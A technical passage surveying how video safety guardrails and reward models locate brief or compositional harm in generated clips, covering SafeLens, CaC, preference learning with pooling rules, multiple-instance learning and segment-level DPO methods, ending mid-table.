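SafeLens, the guardrail by Nahin and colleagues, saves computation by reasoning at length only about difficult videos. In the fast stage, a vision-language model processes the sampled frames once, and a small classifier called a probe uses the model's internal state to assign a probability to each of six harm categories and a safe category. If the highest probability is at least 0.9, SafeLens returns that category. Otherwise, in the slow stage, a second model captions each frame, and the vision-language model reasons in writing about the frames, captions and probabilities before deciding.

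On 535 generated clips, the fast stage alone reached an average accuracy of 73.1 percent across the seven categories in about 0.04 seconds per clip. Sending every clip through the slow stage raised accuracy to 76.7 percent but took about 5 seconds per clip. The combined system also reached 76.7 percent, taking 1.76 seconds per clip on average.

At a higher threshold, the fast stage decides fewer cases but is more accurate on those it decides. In a separate test on real videos, it decided 67.4 percent of cases at a threshold of 0.9 and got 94.9 percent of those right. At 0.5, it decided 96.9 percent and got 85.7 percent of those right. Nahin and colleagues recommend 0.9 as a cautious setting and suggest lower values where speed matters more.

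SafeLens is designed to handle videos that are hard to interpret efficiently, but it can easily miss brief harm because it samples only 2 to 20 frames per video and never more than one per second. The generated test clips last 6.12 seconds on average, so the system usually samples about six frames and misses a wound shown for a quarter of a second about 75 percent of the time. The real videos average 60 seconds, so even 20 frames are about three seconds apart, and the chance of a miss rises to about 92 percent.

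Worse, the slow stage examines the same frames as the fast one. If all six show carrots and salad, captioning and reasoning will only add detail about the carrots and salad. The slow stage probably won't run at all, because six ordinary pictures of cooking should make the probe confident that the clip is safe. A low confidence score indicates that the sampled frames are ambiguous, so it can't be used to detect a missing frame.

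Nahin and colleagues report results by harm category, not by how long the harm lasts, so the effect of these missed moments on SafeLens's accuracy is unknown. A straightforward improvement would be to have the slow stage use some of its time to examine new frames. Deciding when to look again is harder, since the first set of frames may contain nothing suspicious.

### A scan followed by a closer look

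*CaC* ("Concentrate and Concentrate"; Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that does take new frames for its second look. The model detects visual defects in generated video, such as extra fingers, vanishing objects, unreadable text and physically impossible movements. It does not detect harm, but many of these defects are, like the chef's wound, brief, small and surrounded by normal footage.

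CaC works in two steps:

1. It scans the whole clip at 4 frames per second. If it suspects a defect, it gives the start and end of a window and the type of defect.
2. It cuts out that window, samples it again at 8 frames per second and inspects it. It then confirms or rejects the defect and draws a box around the affected area in each frame.

If the closer look doesn't confirm the defect, CaC classifies the clip as normal. The scan can therefore flag possible defects on weak evidence, because the second step can remove some of the false alarms. The second step cannot find a defect outside the proposed window, so the sampling formula still applies to the scan. A scan at four frames per second always captures a defect lasting a quarter of a second but misses one lasting a tenth of a second about 60 percent of the time.

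#### The data behind it

CaC learned the timing from human-annotated frames, not from clip-level labels. The data set contains 30,748 generated clips, half of them with defects. A team of 40 annotators and 10 reviewers went through sampled frames one by one. For every defect, they recorded the first and last frames, the type, the reason it counts as a defect and a box around the affected area. Reviewers checked each annotation and sent errors back for correction. A second group then audited a random 10 percent and returned any batch in which agreement was 95 percent or lower.

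Wang and colleagues next asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from Google, to explain how the frames lead to each annotation. They compared the result with the human annotation and retried up to five times when the two disagreed. They discarded clips for which every attempt failed, which left 15,374 of the 21,396 defective clips. Some of the discarded clips may have had annotation errors, but others probably had defects too subtle for Gemini, so the training data lean towards defects that an existing model can recognize once someone points them out.

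CaC first learned to recognize defects in single frames and draw boxes around them, then learned from whole clips and short windows. In the third and final stage, it was trained on the full two-step procedure with reinforcement learning, and received a higher reward when its window and boxes overlapped more with those of the annotators.

#### How well it finds short defects

The main test uses 1,000 new clips, half normal and half defective. CaC classified 81.7 percent correctly, while the best of the other models reached 56.0 percent, not much better than guessing. Several of the other models gave nearly the same answer for every clip. One detector flagged 98 percent of both the defective and the normal clips.

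CaC caught 91 percent of the defective clips but also wrongly flagged about 28 percent of the normal ones. That false alarm rate may be tolerable in a reward model, which only has to rank clips usefully on average, but it would be far too high for a filter that blocks users' videos. On clips from another research group, accuracy fell to 74.4 percent. CaC wrongly flagged only about 8 percent of the normal clips there, but it caught just 56 percent of the defective ones. A developer would need to recalibrate it for each new source of video.

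A harder test set has 400 clips, all with defects, grouped by how long the defect lasts and how much of the picture it covers. The table shows the percentage of defects that CaC found and the highest percentage found by any of the three other models tested.

| Duration of defect | Share of the picture | CaC | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | Under 20% | 70 | 32 |
| Under 1 second | 20% or more | 69 | 53 |
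| 1 second or longer | Under 20% | 76 | 40 |
| 1 second or longer | 20% or more | 71 | 57 |

Duration made little difference to CaC. Its detection rate was 6 points lower for short defects than for long ones when the defects were small, and 2 points lower when they were large. If the four groups are about equal in size, these gaps could be due to chance. For the other models, defect size mattered more than duration. The best score was 21 points lower for small defects than for large ones when the defects lasted under one second, and 17 points lower when they lasted longer. This suggests that dilution happens within a frame as well as over time. A small injury in the corner of the frame could be hard to detect even if it stays there for the whole clip.

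The results don't show how well models detect the shortest, hardest defects, because the "under 1 second" group combines defects lasting two frames with those lasting twenty. The harder set also contains no normal clips, so a model that flagged every clip would score 100 percent. To limit this problem, Wang and colleagues excluded models that had shown a strong bias towards one answer in the main test.

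CaC's windows were also fairly accurate. Their average temporal IoU with the annotators' windows was 0.695, compared with 0.163 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The boxes were less precise, with an average overlap of 0.34.

#### What the second look contributes

It would be easy to credit the two-step procedure for all of this, but Wang and colleagues' comparisons point more towards the training. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model:

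| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, one look | 51.4% |
| Original model, two looks | 53.7% |
| CaC retrained to use one look | 73.4% |
| CaC trained without a reward for choosing the right window | 62.9% |
| Full CaC | 81.7% |

Giving an untrained model a second look added only 2.3 points, while after training it added about 8. Removing the reward for choosing the right window reduced performance the most. If the first step selects the wrong window, the model examines normal footage closely in the second and labels the clip safe. A developer who wants to use this design to detect harm would therefore need timestamps for harmful moments, or some other way to train the model to choose the right window. Telling an existing model to look twice is unlikely to help much without that training.

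The second look also takes time. CaC needs about 33 seconds per clip, compared with under 4 for UnifiedReward, a simpler reward model that scores general quality. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable in training, where generating the videos takes more than eight times as long as judging them. The delay matters more in moderation, where a user is waiting for the clip.

#### Its effect as a training reward

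To use CaC as a reward model, Wang and colleagues convert its final judgement into a score between 0 and 1. If the model assigns probability $P_{\text{norm}}$ to the word "normal" and $P_{\text{abn}}$ to "abnormal", the score is

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{norm}}}{P_{\text{norm}} + P_{\text{abn}}}.$$

The researchers averaged the CaC score with the score from UnifiedReward, because a generator rewarded only for avoiding defects might produce dull or irrelevant clips. They then trained Wan-2.1-1.3B, a small open video generator, on 240 prompts. Human experts found defects in 29.0 percent of its five-second clips before training, 24.1 percent after training with UnifiedReward alone, and 17.3 percent after training with both scores. Adding CaC therefore accounts for about 7 points of the nearly 12-point reduction.

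The generator doesn't seem to have reduced defects by making videos that barely move, which would have fewer chances to go wrong. An automatic measure of movement rose from 0.347 to 0.597 with UnifiedReward alone and to 0.583 with both rewards.

CaC also reduced defects without any training of the generator. When Wang and colleagues generated five candidates for each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, the defect rate was 25.3 percent using UnifiedReward alone and 21.6 percent using UnifiedReward and CaC together.

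In all of these experiments, the generator received one score per clip. CaC had identified the time window of the defect and a box around it in the picture, but the score included neither, so the training signal applied to good frames as well as bad ones. Wang and colleagues name this as a limitation and propose using the windows and boxes to direct the correction.

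## Recovering segment scores from preferences between whole clips

A harm label and a preference both reach the segments through the pooling rule, but they carry different information. A label puts one clip on the harmful or the safe side of a line, while a preference only puts two clips in order. Most reward models learn from such orderings with the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If $H(A)$ and $H(B)$ are the harm scores of two clips, each pooled from segment scores, the model gives the probability that an annotator judges A safer as

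$$P(A \text{ safer than } B) = \sigma\big(H(B) - H(A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9. Segment scores therefore need a wider range than 0 to 1, which would limit the gap to 1 and the model's predicted probability to about 0.73.

### Which segments take the blame

If the annotator chose A, the loss is $L = -\log \sigma(H(B) - H(A))$. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the segment scores of the two clips, and $p$ the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. Then

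$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = -(1-p)\,\frac{\partial H(B)}{\partial b_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = (1-p)\,\frac{\partial H(A)}{\partial a_i}.$$

Training therefore raises scores in the losing clip and lowers them in the winning one. The factor $1-p$ makes these changes larger when the model assigned the observed choice a lower probability. The pooling rule determines how the changes are divided among the segments.

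Suppose the chef clip loses to a safe clip from the same prompt, and every segment of the safe clip scores 0.05. The chef clip has its usual scores, 0.9 for the wound segment and 0.05 for each of the other 19. The table shows the upward push on the chef clip's segments, with the attention weights held fixed.

| Pooling rule | $p$ | Push on the wound | Push on each harmless segment |
|---|---|---|---|
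| Maximum | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.51 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Top-4 mean | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.11 for three segments, 0 for sixteen |
| Attention-weighted mean | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.008 |

With the mean, training raises the score for chopping carrots exactly as much as the score for the wound. The scores also have to change more in total to fit the annotator's choice. To predict that choice with 90 percent confidence under the maximum, the model must score the wound 2.2 above the safe clip. Under the mean, it could score the wound alone 44 above the safe clip, or all 20 segments 2.2 above it. Training leads to the second outcome because it raises every segment's score equally.

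Training also lowers the scores of the safe clip's segments, which limits how much the harmless segments in the losing clip rise. For a scorer that multiplies a segment's features by fixed weights, the update under mean pooling is proportional to the average features of the losing clip minus those of the winning clip. Anything that fills the same share of both clips cancels out. The chef clip has 12 segments of chopping, 1 of the wound and 7 of salad. If the safe clip has 12 of chopping and 8 of salad, the chopping cancels, the wound's score rises and the salad's score falls by the same amount. Other pairs may have more salad in the losing clip, so over many pairs the changes to the salad's score average out, while the changes to the wound's score do not.

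Mean pooling can therefore find harm from preferences if the developer has many pairs and the two clips in each pair differ in little besides the harm. Clips that a generator makes independently differ in many other ways, including the kitchen, the lighting and the amount of movement. Maximum pooling needs fewer coincidences, but it carries the same risk of lock-in as with harm labels.

### The missing zero point

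Adding 3 to every segment score raises every clip score in the table by 3, so the differences between clips stay the same, and so does the loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general point that the predicted preference depends only on the score difference. Two reward models can therefore fit the same preferences perfectly even if one puts every clip on the harmful side of zero and the other puts none there.

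(Adding up the segment scores instead of averaging them is a partial exception. A constant then adds more to a longer clip, so pairs of unequal length do constrain it, but only by treating length itself as evidence of harm.)

Preferences leave even more undetermined when annotators compare only clips from the same prompt, as in SafeSora. The developer could then add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any predicted preference. Preferences alone would not show whether the safest clip from a prompt about a stabbing is more or less harmful than the worst clip from a prompt about gardening. In practice one network scores all the clips, which somewhat limits how the constants can differ, but there are no labels to check the result against.

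Absolute harm labels supply the missing zero. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a model to score the harmfulness of a chatbot's answers, and their loss carries over directly to clips. Let $y = +1$ for a clip labelled harmful and $y = -1$ for one labelled safe. Then

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(H(B)-H(A)\big) - \log\sigma\big(y_A H(A)\big) - \log\sigma\big(y_B H(B)\big).$$

The second and third terms are also comparisons, but with an imaginary clip that lies exactly on the border between safe and harmful and has a score of zero. Labelling a clip harmful or safe amounts to judging it worse or better than this imaginary clip. *BeaverTails* (2023) used a loss of the same form a few months earlier, also for text.

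On held-out answers, the *Safe RLHF* model agreed with annotators on 70.44 percent of comparisons and 85.83 percent of harm labels. Harmlessness improved much less when the team trained a chatbot against the output of a safety classifier that learned only from the labels, probably because such a classifier learns little about how to rank answers that share a label. SafeSora records both preferences and harm labels, so a developer could use this loss on generated video without new annotation.

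Comparisons and safety labels can conflict. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives a toy example with two answers that annotators labelled safe, one slightly worse than the other. The better answer has a score of −0.9. Five answers to a prompt produce ten pairs, or two comparisons for every label, and at that ratio the best-fitting score for the worse answer is about +0.1, which wrongly classifies it as unsafe. However, the result depends on how often the developer counts each label. The loss printed in *Safe RLHF* includes both answers' labels in every comparison. With one label for each comparison, the worse answer's best-fitting score is −0.45, which is on the safe side of zero.

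SafeSora's annotators had to choose between clips even when both were safe, so this tension arises there too. With maximum pooling, training on such a pair raises the highest segment score in a harmless clip, and only the label term keeps that score below zero.

The clip labels make zero the threshold between harmless and harmful clips, but zero doesn't always separate harmless from harmful segments. It does if the clip's score is the maximum of its segment scores, because a clip then scores above zero exactly when at least one of its segments does. If the clip's score is the mean, and the 19 harmless segments in the chef clip each score −1, the segment showing the wound must score more than 19 for the clip to score above zero. A model that averages therefore doesn't give a moderator a threshold for single segments.

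### When both clips are harmful

Suppose the generator makes two clips from the chef prompt. In clip A, the knife cuts the finger at 3.00 seconds. In clip B, hot oil burns the chef's whole arm at 1.00 second. The annotator tags both clips as harmful and marks A as safer.

| Time | Clip A | Clip B | Safer at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 to 1.25 seconds | Chopping | Burned arm | A |
| 3.00 to 3.25 seconds | Cut finger | Stirring | B |
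| Remainder | Cooking | Cooking | Neither |

If both injuries score 0.5 and every other segment scores −2, maximum pooling gives the two clips equal scores. Then $p$ is 0.5, and the preference pushes the burn's score up by 0.5 and the cut's score down by 0.5. Training on preferences alone would thus lower the scorer's estimate of how harmful a cut finger is, and nothing would stop that score from falling below zero.

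The harm labels push each injury's score up by $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 0.38. Adding the preference gives a net push of 0.88 upwards on the burn and 0.12 downwards on the cut. The cut stops falling when the upward push from its label equals the downward push from the preference, which happens at $H(A) = H(B)/2$. Since the burn keeps rising, this balance point stays above zero. The scorer ends up correctly rating both injuries as harmful and the burn as worse.

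Averaging does worse on this pair. Training on the preference lowers the scores of all 20 segments of clip A, including the cut, and raises the scores of all 20 segments of clip B, including the harmless stirring at 3.00 seconds. B is the safer clip at that moment, so both scores move in the wrong direction.

### Whole-sequence scores as bag labels

Early and colleagues made the link between reward modelling and multiple-instance learning explicit, working with simulated agents rather than video. An agent's *trajectory* is its sequence of states and actions, its *reward* is the score for one step, and its *return* is the total reward over the trajectory. In their formulation, a trajectory is a bag, its steps are the instances, and the return is the bag's label, so the pooling rule is a sum. The model is trained only on returns and has to recover the reward for each step.

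The reward for a step may depend on what happened earlier. To allow for this, three of their four architectures use an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence in order and carries a *hidden state*, a running summary of what it has read:

- The *instance-space neural network* scores every step by itself and adds up the scores.
- The *embedding-space LSTM* reads the whole sequence and predicts the return from the final hidden state. It has no step scores of its own, so the researchers took the change in the predicted return from one step to the next.
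- The *instance-space LSTM* outputs a reward at every step from the hidden state and adds them up.
- The *instance-space LSTM with a skip connection* also passes the features of the current step straight to the output, so the hidden state has to remember only the past.

In four of the five tasks, an agent moves around a square and collects rewards in a treasure zone, and the model receives only the agent's position. In Timer, the agent loses a point for each step in the zone during the first 50 steps and gains a point per step there afterwards. In Moving, the zone slides from side to side. In Key, the zone gives no reward until the agent has visited another zone. In Charger, the reward increases with the time the agent has spent charging. The fifth task, Lunar Lander, rewards a spacecraft for landing, staying on the pad for 50 steps, taking off again and hovering.

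The skip-connection model predicted both returns and rewards best on average. The results for Key show why a developer should check return and reward errors separately. Errors are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Architecture | Error on returns | Error on step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Instance-space neural network | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Embedding-space LSTM | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Instance-space LSTM | 0.488 | 0.002 |
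| Instance-space LSTM with skip connection | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The embedding-space LSTM predicted returns best, yet its step rewards were hardly better than those of the network that ignores history. Its step rewards were calculated afterwards, so they were never checked during training. The other two LSTMs had to produce step rewards that add up to the return. For video, this favours scoring each segment and then pooling the scores, rather than judging the whole clip and working out segment scores afterwards.

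The difference carried over to agents trained on the recovered rewards. In Lunar Lander, only agents trained with the skip-connection model reliably learned to hover. They even outperformed agents trained on the true rewards, perhaps because the model's hidden state was easier to learn from.

Early and colleagues simulated careless annotators by swapping return labels between trajectories in the four navigation tasks. Accuracy declined gradually as more labels were swapped. With fewer than 30 percent of the labels wrong, the skip-connection model still did better than the instance-space neural network with perfect labels on every measure except step rewards in Timer. Random swaps are a mild test, though, because real annotators tend to miss the same kinds of harm repeatedly.

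A program computed all these labels as exact numbers. Unlike an annotator's choice between two clips, an exact return shows how much better one trajectory is than another and fixes the zero point. Early and colleagues left pairwise labels to future work.

### Step rewards from human choices

A year later, *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) took up the pairwise case, learning step rewards for simulated robots from real human choices between two short stretches of behaviour. The model gives each step a reward that depends on everything up to that step, and an importance weight that depends on the whole sequence. The weights sum to 1, so each stretch's score in the Bradley-Terry loss is the attention-weighted mean of its step rewards.

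The researchers annotated between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per task themselves. They also retrained an LSTM of the kind Early and colleagues had proposed, this time on pairs. The table shows how well agents performed after training on each set of rewards, as a normalized score for the first two tasks and a success rate for the third.

| Simulated task | True rewards | Steps scored independently | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
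|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The LSTM worked well with exact returns but less well with preferences. It hardly improved on independent scores in the maze and did worse than them with the robot arm. The new model did much better in the maze, where a few moments matter most. The LSTM here weighted every step equally, so the new model's learned weights may explain part of the difference, but the two models also differ in other ways.

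The most interesting result for localization is a pair of plots from the maze. The importance weights spike when the robot turns towards the goal in one run and when it flips over in another, which are the moments a person would point to. However, these are only two examples, and Kim and colleagues did not measure how often the spikes fall in the right place. Their step rewards also use context from earlier steps, which Jang and Kwon's experiments suggest is risky for instance scores.

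Kim and colleagues also compared human choices with the choices of a program that adds up the true rewards. The two often disagreed, partly because the program missed context such as the direction the robot was heading. On some easy tasks, the simpler models did better with the program's labels than with human ones. Good results on computed labels, including those of Early and colleagues, may therefore overstate how well the same models would do with human labels.

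*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler method that makes it easy to see how credit is assigned. It first estimates one score per trajectory from the preferences. Because preferences don't fix a zero point, it sets either the lowest or the highest score to zero. It then sorts steps into groups using rules such as "altitude below 50", and gives each group the average score of the trajectories that pass through it, weighted by the time each trajectory spends there.

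In video terms, each kind of shot would get the average score of the clips that contain it. This works only when a shot appears in many clips. In one of Bewley and colleagues' flight simulations, a group contained a single step from one of the best trajectories, so it got a high reward even though the aircraft was much too far from its target at that moment. They also found that models could rank whole trajectories about equally well and still differ in how accurately they scored single steps. Here too, a program supplied the preferences.

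### When each clip is better part of the time

Pairs like the two harmful chef clips are the majority, at least for visual quality. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) asked annotators to compare pairs of generated five-second clips one second at a time. In more than 60 percent of the pairs, each clip was better than the other in at least one segment, so a preference between the whole clips would have misjudged part of the pair.

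Comparing two clips second by second makes sense only if the same things happen at the same time in both. To arrange this, the team made two copies of a real video, partly covered each with different noise, and had the generator restore them. The two results share their layout and movement but differ in details, such as whether a hand has the right number of fingers.

Wu and colleagues used these labels to train a generator by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The generator's own accuracy at restoring a clip from noise, compared with that of a frozen copy of itself, serves as the clip's reward. This reward breaks down by segment. If $r_f$ is the reward for segment $f$, and $l_f$ is +1 where clip A is better and −1 where clip B is better, the loss is, up to a scaling constant,

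$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\sum_{f=1}^{F} l_f\,\big(r_f(A) - r_f(B)\big)\right).$$

With a whole-clip preference, every $l_f$ has the same sign, and the generator learns to imitate the winner's defects along with its good parts.

Whole-clip labels also wasted more of the data. Annotators compared 30,000 pairs of whole clips, and only about 10,000 pairs had a clear winner. Labelling 10,000 pairs by segment took about the same total time, and more than 80 percent of those pairs had a clear winner in at least one segment.

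#### Are the labels better, or only more precise?

People might judge short segments more carefully, in which case the timing would not matter. To test this, Wu and colleagues took a majority vote over the segments of each pair and trained on the resulting whole-clip label. They also flipped some segment labels at random and varied the number of labels. The scores below come from an automatic quality model on 128 prompts for videos with difficult movement.

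| Labels used in training | Text alignment | Visual quality | Temporal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-clip preferences | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 |
| Majority vote over segments | 0.847 | 0.342 | 0.608 |
| Segment labels | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 |
| Segment labels, 20% flipped | 0.846 | 0.368 | 0.602 |
| Segment labels, 40% flipped | 0.782 | 0.250 | 0.556 |
| Half as many segment labels | 0.806 | 0.305 | 0.589 |
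| Twice as many segment labels | 0.882 | 0.395 | 0.654 |

The majority vote removed nearly all of the advantage even though it used the same careful judgements, so the gain comes from knowing when each clip is better. On these three measures, segment labels with one in five wrong did about as well as whole-clip preferences or better. When two in five were wrong, they did clearly worse than whole-clip preferences, and also worse than half as many segment labels left intact.

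#### Models judge seconds better than clips

Wu and colleagues also tested how often existing models agree with human preferences:

| Model | One-second segments | Five-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 71.89% | 59.65% |
| VisionReward | 72.45% | 62.11% |
| OpenAI's o3, shown the whole clip | 70.03% | 53.45% |
| OpenAI's o3, voting over segments | 70.03% | 70.59% |

VisionReward, a reward model fine-tuned on human judgements of video, scored about ten points lower on clips than on segments. The two columns use different sets of human labels, which may explain part of the drop. The comparison is cleaner for o3, a general-purpose reasoning model without such fine-tuning, because both of its figures in the last column use the same whole-clip preferences. Judging one second at a time and then voting raised o3's accuracy from little better than chance to the highest in the test.

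The team trained a generator on o3's segment labels for 55,000 pairs. It was nearly as good as the generator trained on human segment labels, but required 5.5 times as many videos.

All of these preferences concern visual quality, and two of the findings may not carry over to safety. Harm may alternate between clips less often than defects do, since most SafeSora clips have no harm tag. Voting is also a poor rule for brief harm. If the chef clip looks marginally safer than its rival in two of its five seconds but shows the wound in another, it wins the vote two to one. A developer would need to have o3 grade how serious each difference is and then base the overall preference on the most serious one.

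### Training on the worst window only

Segment labels are expensive, and Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors*, avoid human labels altogether. Their method, cIPO, covers a real video with noise and has the generator restore it. The original counts as the preferred clip and the restored version as the worse one. The difference between the two also shows when the generator went wrong. If $d_\tau$ is the error in frame $\tau$, cIPO finds the run of $K$ consecutive frames with the highest average,

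$$a^* = \arg\max_a \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau=a}^{a+K-1} d_\tau ,$$

and trains on that window alone. (The frames here are those of the generator's compressed representation of the video.) This is maximum pooling over windows, with an error measure in place of a learned score.

Liu and colleagues tested the window separately from the rest of the method. On prompts about human movement, training on the worst window instead of the whole clip raised an automatic authenticity score from 0.862 to 0.876. The window added 0.015 with each of two other ways of making the worse clip. Motion smoothness improved in all three cases, though one did slightly worse on a measure of flicker. These gains are modest, and smaller than the gain from replacing independently generated clips with restored ones, which raised the score from 0.830 to 0.862.

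The full method also scored above DenseDPO, which reached 0.819. But DenseDPO learned from a reward model's segment scores in that comparison, so the result doesn't show that cIPO beats human segment labels.

cIPO's way of choosing a window would not work for harm. A generator can restore a wound flawlessly, so the wound would have a low error and cIPO would choose a different window. Worse, the original always counts as the preferred clip, even if it shows a real injury. A safety developer could still borrow the second half of the method, using a harm localizer to choose the window and preference training to correct only those frames.

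Such a developer should expect one complication, which comes from the same indifference to absolute levels as the missing zero point. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients that would make the preferred and the worse clip more likely. DPO moves the generator along $g_w - g_l$, so the log-probability of the preferred clip changes in proportion to

$$\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l .$$

When the two clips are nearly identical, their gradients point the same way. If the worse clip's gradient is also larger, the expression is negative, and training makes the preferred clip less likely. The loss still falls, because the worse clip becomes less likely even faster. Liu and colleagues saw this in training and added a penalty that applies whenever the generator fits the preferred clip worse than its frozen copy does. Closely matched pairs are best for locating harm, so a generator trained on them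 would probably need a similar safeguard.

### Reward models that overlook the order of frames

Preferences can teach a model only about differences that decide the annotators' choices. The benchmark *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, October 2026) tested what video reward models had learned, using 8,000 pairs of generated clips made by changing one property at a time. In one test, a clip was cut into six pieces and rearranged so that no piece stayed in its place. The original should win, and people chose it in all 45 pairs they judged.

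The best of nine reward models, VideoReward, chose the original 60.8 percent of the time, and six of the nine were at or below chance. VideoReward did better on a test where frames froze and jumped, at 71.6 percent, but this was still far below the human figure of 93 percent. Four of the other models did worse on that test than on the rearranged clips. But when a much smaller generator made the worse clip, several models were right more than 80 percent of the time.

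Increasing the number of frames from four to each model's maximum raised accuracy on rearranged clips by only 1.5 points on average. VideoReward improved more, reaching 66.1 percent at its best setting, while GPT-4.1 got worse. The frames that sampling skipped evidently do not fully explain the models' errors.

The training pairs are a more likely cause. In standard preference benchmarks, the names of the two generators alone are enough to predict between 74 and 78 percent of the human choices. A reward model can therefore get most pairs right by recognizing a generator's style, just as the scorer in the earlier example could get every label right by reacting to weapons. Li and colleagues trained two reward models with the same design as VideoReward on their constructed pairs, and accuracy on rearranged clips from new prompts rose to 84.9 and 89.5 percent. VideoReward's lower accuracy was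 therefore not due to its design.

A model that scores each segment independently and combines the scores by mean, maximum or top-*k* mean gives the same result whatever order the segments come in. If the cuts fall between segments, the original and the rearranged clip tie exactly. This doesn't matter when the task is to find a wound, but it means the model cannot detect harm that depends on the order of the segments.

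Constructed pairs could also be an easy way to get preferences that do locate harm. A developer could take a harmless clip and splice a quarter-second shot of a wound into a copy at a known time. The two clips would differ only there, so even under mean pooling the gradients from the segments they share would cancel. Li and colleagues warn that an altered clip must still look like plausible output, or a model may learn to detect the alteration. The developer should therefore splice a harmless shot into the safe clip at the same point, so that the scorer can't succeed by detecting the cut.

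## Harm that no single moment contains

A man stirs powder into a glass, and in the next shot a child drinks from it. An annotator who watches the whole clip labels it harmful, but the same annotator would label either shot safe if shown it alone. Every segment label $y_i$ is therefore 0 while the clip label $Y$ is 1, so the standard assumption that $Y = \max_i y_i$ is false for this clip, even though the annotator made no mistake.

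### What training does when no segment is harmful

Training with maximum pooling must still give the harmful clip a high score, and it can do so only by giving a high score to one of the segments. Suppose a training set has 100 harmful clips that show the stirring and then the drinking. Another 300 clips show a child drinking with no powder, 20 show somebody stirring sugar into tea with no child, and all 320 are safe. If every other shot scores 0, and the scores for stirring and drinking are $p$ and $d$, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels is

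$$L = -100\log\max(p,d) - 20\log(1-p) - 300\log(1-d).$$

The lowest loss is at $d = 0$ and $p = 100/120 \approx 0.83$. The scorer marks the stirring in every harmful clip because stirring is the rarer of the two shots in safe clips. At a threshold of 0.5, it classifies 400 of the 420 clips correctly and wrongly flags the other 20, which all show people sweetening their tea. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016) warn in their survey *Multiple Instance Learning* that a learner may wrongly mark a harmless item as positive because it often appears alongside a positive one, but in this example both shots are harmless.

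Adding safe clips resolved the confusion between the weapon and the injury, but here it makes the scorer less accurate. With 150 safe clips of stirring, $p$ falls to 0.4 and the scorer misses every harmful clip. No other scores would separate the harmful clips from the safe ones either. To flag the harmful clips, $p$ or $d$ must exceed the threshold, and then the scorer also flags the safe clips that show the same shot.

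Raff and Holt also ran two tests of this situation on synthetic bags. In both, a bag is positive only if it contains two different kinds of item, and negative bags contain just one of the two. In the first test, the "poison" item again appears in negative bags during training and in positive bags during testing. In the second, negative bags have one or two copies of a single kind of item in training but 35 to 40 copies in testing, which exposes any model that has only learned to count.

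| Model | Test AUC, poison item moved | Test AUC, many copies |
|---|---|---|
| mi-Net (maximum pooling) | 0.000 | 0.496 |
| MI-Net | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Attention pooling | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| GNN-MIL | 0.678 | 0.000 |
| CausalMIL | 0.500 | 0.602 |
| Hopfield | 0.503 | 0.515 |

Maximum pooling did badly on both tests, although its AUC on the first test's training bags was 0.999. Raff and Holt attribute this gap to overfitting. MI-Net did best on the second test, but it ranked every bag the wrong way round on the first, where one positive item was enough to make a bag positive. CausalMIL passed the first test but was close to guessing on the second. None of the seven methods is a reliable choice for a developer whose clips contain both wounds and poisoned drinks.

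### A clip and its shuffle

Order adds a further difficulty. Let $f_1,\dots,f_T$ be the frames of a clip $V$, let $s$ score each frame independently, and let $g$ be any pooling rule that ignores order. If $V_\pi$ is the same clip with its frames shuffled, then

$$S(V_\pi) = g\big(\{s(f_{\pi(1)}),\dots,s(f_{\pi(T)})\}\big) = g\big(\{s(f_1),\dots,s(f_T)\}\big) = S(V).$$

The middle step holds because shuffling changes the order of the scores but not the collection of scores. (If the system samples frames, the shuffle has to rearrange the sampled frames only, since shuffling the whole clip can change which ones it samples.)

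The maximum, the mean, the top-*k* mean and log-sum-exp all ignore the order of the frame scores. Suppose a man stirs powder into a glass and a child then drinks from it. If the child drinks first and the man stirs powder into the empty glass afterwards, the clip is harmless but gets the same score. Any threshold that flags one clip also flags the other, and scoring more frames or training on more data cannot separate them. People can tell such clips apart. Cao and colleagues found that viewers would block 70.6 percent of harmful clips shown in order but 16.0 percent of the same clips shuffled, while checking frames one by one could not distinguish the two versions.

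### Combination without order

Some compositional harm does not depend on the order of the shots. If one shot shows a woman's face and name, and another shows her front door and house number, together they reveal where she lives, whichever comes first. Similarly, a photograph shows a beach only if it contains both sand and water.

An order-free pool can represent this kind of harm if it combines features instead of finished scores. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, showed that, when items come from a countable set, a function ignores their order exactly when it has the form

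$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X}\phi(x)\Big),$$

where $\phi$ turns each item into numbers and $\rho$ acts on the total. For the woman's clip, $\phi$ could be (1, 0) for the face, (0, 1) for the door and (0, 0) for everything else, and $\rho$ could flag the clip when both totals are at least 1. Two shots of the face give (2, 0) and pass. The same formula can never detect the poisoned drink, because the total is the same in either order.

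| Harm depends on | Example | Simplest scorer that can represent it |
|---|---|---|
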